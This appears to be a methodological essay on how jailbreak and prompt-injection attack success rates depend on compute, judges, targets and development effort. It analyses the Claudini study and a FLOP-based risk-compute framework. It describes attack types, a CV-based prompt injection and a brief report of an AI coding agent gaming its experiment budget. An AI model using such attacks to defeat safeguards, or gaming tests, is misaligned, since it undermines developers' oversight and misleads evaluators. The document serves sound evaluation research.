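# Comparing attack and defence results obtained with different compute, targets and development effort

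## What an attack success rate measures and what it depends on

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon, and often add further defences. Researchers test these defences by attacking them, and usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals that the attack achieved. A goal is typically one harmful request that the attacker wants answered. Readers use these rates to rank both defences and attacks, but this is difficult because the rate also depends on many things besides the quality of the defence or the attack.

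### Attacks, defences and judges

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks ranging from strings of gibberish to the kind of persuasion people use on each other.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that the user's model will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it. Current models enforce no boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text, since both are tokens from which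 to predict the next one.

Some defences train the model further, while others add a safeguard model, a separate model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, for example, classifies messages according to a written policy. *Claudini* (2026) points out that an attacker must get past the safeguard model before getting a forbidden answer from the model behind it. The "target model" in an attack study can therefore be a chatbot, a safeguard model or a whole system.

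Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers set during training, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the probability of a given output. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as does anyone using a closed commercial model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Under Pressure* that an attacker can sometimes get round this limit by preparing a white-box attack on an open model and then using the result on a closed one.

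Finally, a judge has to decide whether the attack worked. People can do this, but a study may produce thousands of responses, so most studies use a program. The crudest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. Others use a language model to assess the response. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand and compared six model-based judges with the labels. The judges agreed with the labels 77% to 92% of the time and missed 6% to 52% of the real successes.

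### A share of goals

The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, or of attempts. It is normally neither. The usual definition is

ASR = (goals with at least one response that the judge accepts) ÷ (all goals).

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that the ASR is "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses", and one of their experiments shows how much the two fractions can differ. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without a jailbreak. Using the same judge, the ASR was 0% with one response per request and 50% with 100 responses per request. An ASR of 50% requires only one bad response to each of 25 requests, or 25 out of 5,000 responses, so the share of bad responses could be as low as 0.5%.

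The definition also doesn't account for how much of the budget each success used. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success adds one to the count whether it took a single query or the entire budget.

Some studies generate only one response per goal and also call the result an ASR. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing the two kinds of rate to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

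### What moves the number

It helps to write the rate as a function:

ASR = f(defence, attack, budget, target output, judge, goals, prior development).

"Defence" here includes the target model and its settings, such as how much randomness it uses when generating text. Each of the other six factors can change the attack success rate without any change to the defence, and some can change which of two defences looks better.

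The choice of attack alone can change whether a defence appears to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks, with ten steps each, on the open model Qwen3-4B and on a version of it with additional safety training. The extra training seemed to do harm under a gradient-based attack, where the attack success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The rate fell from 98% to 75% under an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and barely changed under a set of fixed templates, going from 86% to 83%. Someone who saw only one of these results could misjudge the safety training.

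Budgets can change the ranking of attacks in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, one based on rewriting requests and one based on nested fiction. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 responses per goal and the nested-fiction attack could draw only one. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack's rate was 50 points lower. For the second comparison, they also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit alone may not explain the whole change.

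An attack success rate also depends on the target text. Many white-box attacks search for an input that makes the model produce an exact text chosen in advance, rather than searching directly for a harmful answer, and some texts are much harder to force than others. *Claudini* reports success rates of 80% against a safeguard model and 100% against a model hardened against prompt injection, but the target text was different in each case. Forcing the text does not always achieve the attacker's goal, either. Boreiko and colleagues saw attacks on Gemma-7B quickly make the target opening very probable, but the model then refused immediately after it.

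The choice of judge produces the largest gaps in measured success rates. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and pooled the results for three models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when every response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using detailed instructions. The researchers read 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help.

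Using the same judge for two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which an attack succeeds half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other, the measured success rates will average 46% and 60%.

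The goals matter because some requests labelled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests from a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues and found harmless questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests on political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the full set without any attack, which is hard to interpret as a measure of danger.

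A difference between two attack success rates can be attributed to the defence only when the other six factors they depend on are equal. *SecPO* (2026) comes fairly close to meeting this condition. It compares two ways of training a model to resist prompt injection, using the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the same attacks for both. It also checks that neither defence works by ruining the model, and the two versions average 47.3% and 47.5% on six tests of ordinary ability. This design cannot show whether the attacks suit both defences equally well.

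### Counting the computing

Researchers state attack budgets in several units: target calls (responses that the target model generates), tokens, time, money, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Nobody counts these one by one. The standard estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, T:

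forward pass ≈ 2 × N × T

backward pass ≈ 4 × N × T

A forward pass runs text through the model, either to generate a response or to see how probable one is. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes two operations per parameter per token. A backward pass computes gradients, so only attacks that use gradients need one. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, explains that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass because training needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer.

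One forward pass of 200 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes 2 × 8 billion × 200, or 3.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, so 1,000 passes take 3.2 × 10¹⁵. Adding a backward pass to each takes another 6.4 × 10¹⁵, for a total of 9.6 × 10¹⁵. *Claudini* allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack in its test on the safeguard model, enough for about 94,000 of these forward passes.

The estimate is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues leave out of N the parameters of the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. They also leave out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which is small as long as the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers it uses to represent a token). The factor of two for the backward pass is a convention, and the research organisation Epoch AI puts it close to two in most classic settings but finds values from one to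 three. An attack doesn't change the weights, so by the reasoning in *CWM* it could skip part of the computation that training requires. The exact factor had little effect when Ehghaghi and colleagues varied their own between two and four. The compute for a step of their gradient-based attack changed by about 1% for large models and 5% for the smallest, because forward passes accounted for most of it.

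The choice of which passes to count matters much more. Ehghaghi and colleagues include those of the target model, any model that helps to write the attack, and the judge. Their judge reads around 2,000 tokens at a time, while the target's responses are 180 to 320 tokens long. An 8-billion-parameter judge that read 2,000 tokens after each of the thousand passes above would add 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, ten times the compute used by the forward passes themselves. It seems sensible to follow Boreiko and colleagues, who count the judge when the attack relies on it, for example to know when to stop. Scoring the results afterwards is not part of the attack, so that compute should be left out.

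### Running an attack and developing one

The formula covers only the running of an attack on one goal. It leaves out the effort of developing the attack, which includes experiments, tuning, computing and human time. Boreiko and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who copies a ready-made jailbreak from an online list and so uses zero FLOPs, however much effort went into finding it. They add that two well-known automated attacks start from prepared prompts and so appear to take less effort than they do.

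*Claudini* reports the compute used to develop an attack separately from the compute used to run it. Its researchers had AI coding agents write and improve attack programs. In each of two development runs against the safeguard model, an agent carried out 100 experiments on a single harmful request, with 10¹⁵ FLOPs per experiment. The researchers then tested the best programs on 40 held-out requests, with a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per request. The 100 experiments in a run therefore total about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, a third of the budget for attacking one held-out request. That total excludes the compute used by the agents themselves and the human work behind the 33 published attacks they started from.

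An experiment's budget can also leave out work done in earlier experiments. Late in one run, the agent began starting each experiment from the best result of the previous ones. Each experiment still kept to its nominal budget, but its result also depended on that earlier work. The researchers classed this as gaming the test, and the improvement did not carry over to the held-out requests.

An attacker pays the development cost once and the running cost for every goal. If development costs D and running the attack on each goal costs R, attacking m goals costs D + mR, or D/m + R per goal. A large D may therefore be prohibitive for an attacker with one goal but hardly matter to an attacker with thousands.

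### What should be equal?

Few would now defend comparing attack success rates (ASRs) alone, but there is no agreement on what to do instead. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps every attack at its originally published settings, because a common budget might push a method away from the conditions it was built for. It also plots token use beside the ASR. Others want to hold something fixed, and there are four main candidates.

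Ehghaghi and colleagues favour comparing results at equal compute. They borrow the "work factor" from classical security, which measures a system's strength by the effort needed to break it. *Fair ASR* (2026) instead recommends equal access to the target, measured in target calls, partly because outsiders generally cannot determine how many FLOPs a closed model uses. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that success rates can be compared only if success means the same thing on both sides. *Claudini* represents the view that a defence should face the strongest attack anyone can tailor to it, even if every defence then faces a different attack.

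## Why 80% against one defence and 100% against another do not rank them

The best attacks in *Claudini* succeeded on 80% of goals against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and on 100% of goals against Meta-SecAlign-70B. These rates don't show that GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is the stronger defence, because the two tests differed in nearly every condition that affects an attack success rate, and the differences don't all favour the same defence.

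### The two defences

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B writes out its reasoning about the developer's policy before it gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). A success rate against the safeguard therefore applies to one policy and one effort setting, and could differ under others.

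Meta-SecAlign-70B (SecAlign for short) answers the user itself. Its developers trained it to ignore instructions in the material it reads. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes how they started with ordinary tasks, each with an instruction and some data. They hid a second task at a random position in the first task's data and had the original model answer each task separately. They then gave the model the combined input and trained it to prefer the answer to the first task over the answer to the hidden one. The trained model takes no more compute to run than the original.

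The safeguard is meant to stop users from getting harmful help, while SecAlign is meant to protect users from third parties. A developer worried about prompt injection can't solve the problem by switching to the safeguard, whatever the two success rates are, and many developers would want both kinds of protection.

### How the tests differed

| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
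| Best attack success rate | 80% | 100% |
| Best rate for an older method | 48% | 82% |
| Budget per attack | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| Target output | A benign verdict with no reasoning before it | One fixed word |
| Length of text the attack could add | 30 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Test set | 40 harmful queries | 50 benign instructions |
| Where agents developed the attacks | On the safeguard itself | On unrelated models, with random target texts |

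The gap between 80% and 100% is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 and 50 goals. The safeguard result is 32 successes out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of 65.2% to 89.5%. The SecAlign result is 50 out of 50, with an interval of 92.9% to 100%. These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable near 0% and 100% than the textbook formula, and they don't overlap. If the eight failures were scattered at random over all 90 goals, the chance that all eight would land among the safeguard's 40 would be about 1 in 1,000.

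The intervals leave out one source of luck. Each headline figure is the best result among several methods, and picking the best tends to inflate a score. *Claudini* mentions, for instance, that its researchers included the method that reached 100% in a further evaluation partly because it did so well on SecAlign. The larger problem is that the two tests measured different things, so running each on 1,000 goals would make the figures very precise but no easier to compare.

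### Three times the FLOPs, but how much more search?

The attack on SecAlign had 3.3 times the compute budget of the attack on the safeguard, but SecAlign is also 3.5 times as large, so each token takes more compute. This weakens one of the explanations in an online summary of *Claudini*, which lists the extra compute among the reasons for the higher success rate against SecAlign. The summary rightly warns that the gap "isn't about which defense is stronger".

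Dividing a budget by 2N, the cost of running one token forward through a model with N parameters, gives the number of token passes that the budget can pay for:

safeguard: 3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 20 × 10⁹) = 7.5 million token passes

SecAlign: 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.1 million token passes

On this count the two attacks had nearly the same amount of search. The extra FLOPs went on running a bigger model.

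However, the safeguard is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The number of operations per token depends on these active parameters, not on the total. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the model from which OpenAI made the safeguard, and lists 20.91 billion parameters in total but only 3.61 billion active ones. OpenAI gives the same figures, rounded, for the safeguard itself. SecAlign uses all of its parameters for every token, so its figure stays the same. The safeguard's becomes:

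3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 3.61 × 10⁹) ≈ 42 million token passes

That is almost six times as many as for SecAlign. The number rises further, to about 50 million, if N also excludes the output layer, which has roughly 0.6 billion parameters and is counted as active in the model card.

So it matters which N the researchers used. Their appendix defines it as "the number of trainable non-embedding parameters" and does not mention active parameters. Read literally, that definition counts every expert, so N is about 19.8 billion for the safeguard. The budget would then run out after 7.6 million token passes, when the hardware had performed only about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a fifth of the stated budget, because most experts are inactive for any given token.

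| What N includes for the safeguard | N | Token passes on the safeguard | Token passes on SecAlign | FLOPs actually performed on the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-embedding parameters (the literal reading) | 19.8 billion | 7.6 million | 7.1 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Active parameters only | 3.6 billion | 42 million | 7.1 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Under the literal reading, the SecAlign attack used about 18 times the actual computing and slightly fewer token passes. If the software counted active parameters instead, the SecAlign attack used 3.3 times the computing and about a sixth of the token passes. The literal reading seems more likely, since it is what the appendix says. The SecAlign attack did not get three times as much search under either reading.

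Token passes are only a rough measure of search because attacks use them differently. The attack that reached 100% on SecAlign runs a backward pass with each forward pass, which triples the compute per token and leaves at most about 2.4 million tokens. The leading attacks on the safeguard run one backward pass for dozens or hundreds of forward passes, so they get close to the full 7.6 million. A backward pass gives information about many possible changes at once, so processing three times as many tokens doesn't mean searching three times as thoroughly. A count of token passes is therefore most useful for comparing attacks of the same type.

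The other reason is prompt length. To try one candidate input, an attack has to run the whole prompt and the target output through the model. Suppose this takes 750 tokens on the safeguard and 250 on SecAlign. (These numbers are made up, but the safeguard's prompt has to contain a policy, so it could well be longer.) Then 7.5 million token passes allow 10,000 tries on the safeguard, while 7.1 million allow more than 28,000 on SecAlign. The attack on SecAlign would get almost three times as many tries for nearly the same number of token passes.

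Software can shrink this advantage by computing the unchanging start of a prompt once and storing the result. The researchers' default agent settings turn this feature on. The published FLOP formula counts every input and output token in full, even those whose results are stored. The actual compute could therefore be well below the nominal amount, especially where a long policy comes before the attacker's text. Calculating how many candidates each attack could try would require the prompt lengths and the exact accounting rules as well as the two budgets.

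### Differences in the task

The attack on the safeguard had to make the model skip its reasoning and go straight to a benign verdict, whereas the attack on SecAlign only had to force a single word. Longer exact outputs are generally harder to force, so this difference could account for some or all of the gap in success rates even if the two models were equally easy to manipulate.

The attacker also has different work left after each kind of success. An attacker who beats the safeguard still needs an answer from the model behind it. If that model answered half of the queries that got through, an 80% success rate against the safeguard would become 40% for the whole attack. An attacker who beats SecAlign has made the defended model output a harmless word during an ordinary task. That is a reasonable sign that the model will follow injected text, but a real attacker would want something more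 useful, such as a private document, which might be harder to get.

The tests also used different kinds of goals. The safeguard's 40 queries are about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which safety training is especially likely to cover. SecAlign's 50 instructions and the word the attack had to produce are harmless, so a general reluctance to help with dangerous requests would not hinder the attack. The SecAlign test measures resistance to being redirected, not resistance to harmful requests.

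The attack on the safeguard could add 30 tokens of text, and the attack on SecAlign could add 20. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by the size of the model's vocabulary, so more inputs should work. The ten extra tokens should therefore help an attacker with unlimited compute, but they could help or hurt one with a fixed budget, who has to search more positions with the same compute.

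The researchers tested both models with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory but may have affected the two defences differently. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* says that OpenAI had already used a 4-bit format for over 90% of the original model's weights during the later stages of training. The researchers used a different 4-bit format, but the rounding still probably changed the safeguard less than it changed SecAlign. They ran the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of SecAlign at 16 bits. The online summary of *Claudini* proposes repeating the test on the 70-billion-parameter version without the rounding, which would be an easy way to find out how much of the 100% depends on it.

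The success rate against SecAlign could also be lower than 100% for an attacker who hides an instruction in an email, because that attacker can only send text. The researchers gave the model their attacks as lists of token numbers. They note that some of these lists, once converted to text, may turn into different tokens when a model reads them.

### Differences in development

The agents developed their attacks on the safeguard by running them against the safeguard itself. They developed the attacks they later used on SecAlign on unrelated models, where the task was to force the model to output random strings of tokens. In the March version of the study, they used three such models. An appendix to the later version lists only one, Qwen2.5-7B, for the run that produced the winning method.

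The attack on SecAlign succeeded on every goal even though it was developed without any access to SecAlign, while the attack on the safeguard had practised on its target and still failed on a fifth of the queries. The safeguard would very likely be the harder model to attack if the other conditions had been equal or had favoured the attack on it.

But the differences did not all favour the same attack. Practice on the actual target should have helped the attack on the safeguard, and the longer input may have helped too. The more complicated target output should have hindered it, and so should the long prompt, unless the stored computation made up for it. The number of token passes was either about equal or strongly in its favour, depending on N. We can't tell which attack had the overall advantage without knowing how large each effect was on these two models.

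The way the researchers chose the compute budgets weakens the ranking further. According to *Claudini*, they set each experiment's budget at a level where older methods would achieve meaningful results. This is sensible for comparing attacks, since they can't be compared using a test on which they all score 0% or all score 100%. But it partly hides differences between defences. If researchers raise the budget on a difficult target until the older attacks begin to work, and lower it on an easy one, the success rates could be similar even if one defence takes a hundred times as much compute to beat.

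The 100% success rate also does not show how much of its budget the attack needed. If all 50 successes had come in the first 1% of the budget, SecAlign would be a much weaker defence than if they had required all of it.

### The numbers changed between versions

The first version of the study, posted in March 2026, had quite different headline figures from the June 2026 version.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
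|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, best attack developed by agents | 40% | 80% |
| Safeguard, best older method | at most 10% | 48% |
| SecAlign, best attack developed by agents | 100% | 100% |
| SecAlign, best older method | 56% | 82% |

Ranking the defences by their headline rates would have shown a gap of 60 percentage points in March and 20 points in June. The models were the same in both months, but the attack success rate against OpenAI's safeguard doubled because it was measured differently.

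Better attacks found by the agents can explain only a small part of the increase, even though the later version includes a second development run on the safeguard and runs with other AI agents. The best method from the first run scored 40% in March and scores 75% in the main results of the later version, with the same published settings. The best older method also rose from at most 10% to 48%. Since an unchanged attack and the older methods all do much better on the same defence, something about the test or the software has probably changed too.

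The study does not explain what changed. The ratio between the budgets for SecAlign and the safeguard seems to have stayed the same, since the online summary of the March version already describes it as threefold, but the researchers could have changed both budgets together. A different input length, target output or success criterion could also have raised the rates, as could fixing a software error. The available documents do not show which of these explanations is right. An appendix to the later version still gives 40% for the method that the main results put at 75%.

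The website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still has two entries for the study, one with the March figures and one with the later ones. Two people can therefore cite the same study correctly and disagree by a factor of two about how often the attack on the safeguard succeeds. Anyone who quotes a rate from the study should also give the version's date.

The revisions affected the comparison between old and new attacks less evenly. On the safeguard, the agents' best attack still led the older methods by 30 points or a little more, but as a ratio its lead fell from at least fourfold to less than twofold. On SecAlign, the lead shrank from 44 points to 18. The new attacks led in both versions, so the finding that they do better looks more reliable than the size of their lead.

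### Comparisons that the study supports

The study is much better suited to comparing attack methods on one defence at one budget, which it was designed to do. On the safeguard, the best new attack succeeded on 32 of 40 queries and the best older one on 19, with the same target output and the same limit on added text. The 95% intervals are 65.2% to 89.5% and 32.9% to 62.5%, so chance is again an unlikely explanation. On SecAlign, the new attack succeeded on all 50 instructions and the older one on 41. The nine differences were all in the same direction, which would happen about once in 256 times if each method were equally likely to be the one that succeeded.

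These results compare search procedures, not the older attacks as published. Nine of the 33 older methods had components specific to jailbreaking, such as a judge that guides the search or a penalty for refusals. The researchers removed or replaced most of these components so that every method would have the same task of forcing the model to produce a fixed text. They say that a method that does badly under these conditions isn't necessarily weak. The comparison also holds only for the budgets tested, because the order of two attacks can reverse when the budget changes. The agents had also tuned the new attacks extensively, so the older ones may not have had an equal chance.

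The study also supports a claim about each defence separately. An attacker with the model's weights and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the researchers' count, can get at least 80% of this set of queries past the safeguard as they configured it. An attacker with 10¹⁸ FLOPs can redirect SecAlign, in its 4-bit form, on every instruction in the other set. Either result refutes a claim that the defence withstands white-box attacks of that size. Both are lower bounds on what an attacker can do, because a better attack could raise the first figure or reach the second with less compute. They therefore don't rank the defences, since the best possible attack could get anywhere from about 80% to 100% of the queries past the safeguard, and defeating SecAlign could take any amount of compute up to the budget.

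## The view that computing should be equal

One way to handle unequal tests is to measure every attack's computing work on a common scale and compare results at equal amounts of work. Ehghaghi and colleagues make the fullest case for using FLOPs as that scale. Their data support part of the case, but also show how much a FLOP count depends on things other than a model's resistance.

### The case for FLOPs

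Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the usual measure, attack success rate, does not show how much effort an attack takes. In their example, two models receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

Counting attempts would distinguish these two models, but it ignores how much compute each attempt uses. The target model scores 128 candidate inputs in each step of the gradient-based attack they tested but generates only one response in each step of their template attack, so ten steps of each use different amounts of compute. FLOPs provide a single unit for the compute used to score candidates, calculate gradients, generate responses and run any other model that helps with the attack.

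FLOPs also don't depend on hardware. The same attack may take ten times as long on an older chip or with badly written software, but the number of operations stays about the same, so laboratories with different equipment can compare results. Anyone who cares about energy, time or money can convert the FLOP count into those units.

A ranking of attacks by FLOPs may not carry over to time or money. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it does because each is FLOPs multiplied by some factor, but this requires the factor to be the same for the attacks being compared. Chips usually work more efficiently when they score many candidates side by side than when they generate one response token by token. The researchers acknowledge that FLOPs leave out memory bandwidth, latency and how easily the work runs in parallel. Two attacks with similar FLOP counts could therefore rank in the opposite order by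 dollar cost.

The deeper argument comes from classical security. Anyone can break a cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers ask how much work an attack takes, which they call the work factor. They consider a cipher secure if no realistic attacker could do that much work. Ehghaghi and colleagues want the same standard for language models. If attackers weigh effort against gains, a defender can deter them by making attacks take enough work, even if the model's refusals are imperfect. The same unit can also measure the defender's work, as in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024).

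This is a good reason to measure effort, but the numbers are far below those in cryptography. The largest compute figure that Ehghaghi and colleagues report for breaking a model on half of the requests is 521 TFLOPs per request (one TFLOP is 10¹² FLOPs), which a single modern data-centre chip can do in seconds. None of their models has a work factor that would deter anyone, so for now the figures are useful for comparing models but not for calling one of them secure.

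### Risk-compute curves

The basic tool is a curve that relates success to compute. In each trial, an attack takes up to λ steps on one goal and stops as soon as it succeeds. Ehghaghi and colleagues define

risk R(λ) = (trials that succeed within λ steps) ÷ (all trials)

compute C(λ) = (FLOPs used by all trials up to step λ) ÷ (all trials)

R is just the ASR with a limit of λ steps. The risk-compute curve plots R against C as λ grows.

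In an invented example, an attack is tried on four goals, with up to three steps for each, and every step uses 10 TFLOPs. It succeeds on two goals at the first step and on a third at the second step, and it fails on the fourth. After one step the risk is 50% and the average compute per goal is 10 TFLOPs. After two steps the risk is 75% and the average is 15 TFLOPs, because the two trials that succeeded at the first step have already stopped. After three steps the risk is still 75% and the average is 17.5 TFLOPs.

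Two numbers summarise the curve. *Compute to 50% risk* is the lowest average compute at which the risk is at least 50%, which is 10 TFLOPs in the example. It is infinite if the risk never reaches 50%. *Average efficiency* is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute, and a higher value means the attacker gets more for each unit of compute. This definition gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation must include another division by compute that the formula omits.

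### Ten models and three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used the gradient, rewriting and template attacks, each with at most ten steps. They took 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, both public collections, and ran every configuration with ten random seeds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged each response.

Four of the models are successive stages of Tulu3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The base model was trained only to continue text. Its developers then trained it on example answers (SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR). The table gives the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

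| Tulu3 stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| SFT | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The model was hardest to attack after SFT, and later training made it easier to attack, which is a useful warning for developers who release the last stage by default. But ranking the stages by ASR gives the same order under all three attacks, apart from the base model's ties at 100%. Measuring compute mostly adds the size of the differences. Under templates, the final model takes about half as much compute to break as the SFT model.

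The 50% cut-off also creates some artificial contrasts. Templates reached almost exactly 50% on the SFT model, so a slightly worse result would have changed the figure from 52.4 to infinity. Some other differences are too small to interpret. On JailbreakBench, the gradient attack had an ASR of 58% on both the DPO and the RLVR model, and Ehghaghi and colleagues call the RLVR model's extra 11 TFLOPs a notable barrier. But the estimates are 482.9 ± 24.2 for DPO and 494.1 ± 20.4 for RLVR, so chance could easily explain the difference, and on HarmBench the DPO model has the higher estimate.

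Compute adds more to the comparison of Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version, where the model with the higher ASR depended on the attack. The gradient attack never reached 50% risk on the ordinary model but reached it on the safety-trained one with 189.0 TFLOPs. The safety-trained model took more compute to break with the rewriting attack (44.8 TFLOPs against 31.3) and with templates (24.5 against 21.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training, which used attacks written in natural language, didn't prepare the model for the odd strings that a gradient attack finds.

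The two models' risk-compute curves cross under the rewriting attack. With little compute, the attack works better against the safety-trained model than against the ordinary one, and with more compute the reverse is true. The compute needed to reach 50% risk doesn't show this, because it gives only one point on each curve. This is the best argument for risk-compute curves, and I think one should print the whole curve.

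A classical work factor measures the known attack that takes the least work, not whichever one a researcher runs. Templates needed the least compute to reach 50% risk on all nine models that the researchers attacked directly. By that standard, safety training raised the work factor of Qwen3-4B from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, about 16%. The model's weakness to the gradient attack doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only half of the requests to succeed, because templates reach that level with far less compute. An attacker who wants nearly all of them to succeed would choose a different attack. Against the ordinary model, the rewriting attack reached 98%, while templates stopped at 86% after ten steps.

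An average over all requests can also hide weak spots. When the attack used templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more efficient against the safety-trained model than against the ordinary one.

### How much of a twentyfold increase is resistance?

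Under the gradient attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 20.0 TFLOPs for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 399.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, a factor of 20. Under the template attack, it rose only from 8.2 to 22.8, a factor of 2.8. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects strongly against attacks that use a lot of compute but only weakly against those that use little.

However, the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its parameter count. Most of the increase would have occurred even if attacks on both models had succeeded after the same number of steps. Working out how much of the increase comes from resistance to attack requires an estimate of the compute per step, and the published figures for this conflict.

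The trouble starts with the judge. The paper states that the judge reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per response. At 2,000 tokens, a judge with 8 billion parameters uses

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs per call.

Yet the smallest model's total under templates is 8.2 TFLOPs, which must include at least one judge call per request.

The stated length of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens is probably a count of characters. According to an appendix, the software cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before the judge sees them. Even with the judge's instructions, that makes roughly 1,000 tokens at most, so the stated length can't be right. If the figures are characters, they come to about 500 tokens, and a call takes about 8 TFLOPs. The small model's own response adds at most about 0.3 TFLOPs, which brings the total very close to the reported 8.2.

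If so, the judge uses at least 96% of the compute needed to "break" the smallest model with templates, and a judge half the size would nearly halve the figure. The total also appears to cover just one step. In the paper's algorithm, the judge assesses the response to the original prompt before the attack makes any changes. The smallest model therefore seems to have answered at least half of the harmful requests when asked directly, with the 8.2 TFLOPs being the compute used to generate and judge the response.

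The gradient attack is harder to reconstruct. The paper says the attack scores text 80 to 120 tokens long, but this might be another count of characters. The table covers both possibilities, using a length of 100 and the corrected figure for the judge's compute.

| Gradient attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
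| Cost of a step if the length is in tokens (TFLOPs) | 21 | 195 | 9-fold |
| Average steps this implies | about 1 | about 2 | 2-fold |
| Cost of a step if the lengths are in characters (TFLOPs) | 11 | 55 | 5-fold |
| Average steps this implies | about 2 | about 7 | 4-fold |

If lengths are measured in tokens, the attack succeeds against the small model at the first step, before it has optimised anything, and against the larger one after about two steps. But a single step against the Tulu3 base model would then take about 220 TFLOPs, when the reported total for that model is 59.3. If lengths are measured in characters, a step against the base model takes about 61 TFLOPs, which is close to the reported total. This makes characters a plausible unit, although the paper states that all lengths are exact token counts. The appendices don't settle which unit was used.

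By either calculation, the larger model's higher compute per step accounts for a factor of five to nine, and its greater resistance for a factor of only two to four. By the same calculations, the template attack took about one step on the small model and between two and three on the large one. Measured in steps, then, the larger model's advantage is similar or somewhat greater against the gradient attack, a much smaller contrast than 20 against 2.8. The ASRs support a weaker version of the conclusion. After ten steps, the gradient attack's rate fell from 99% on the small model to 73% on the large one, while the template attack's rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

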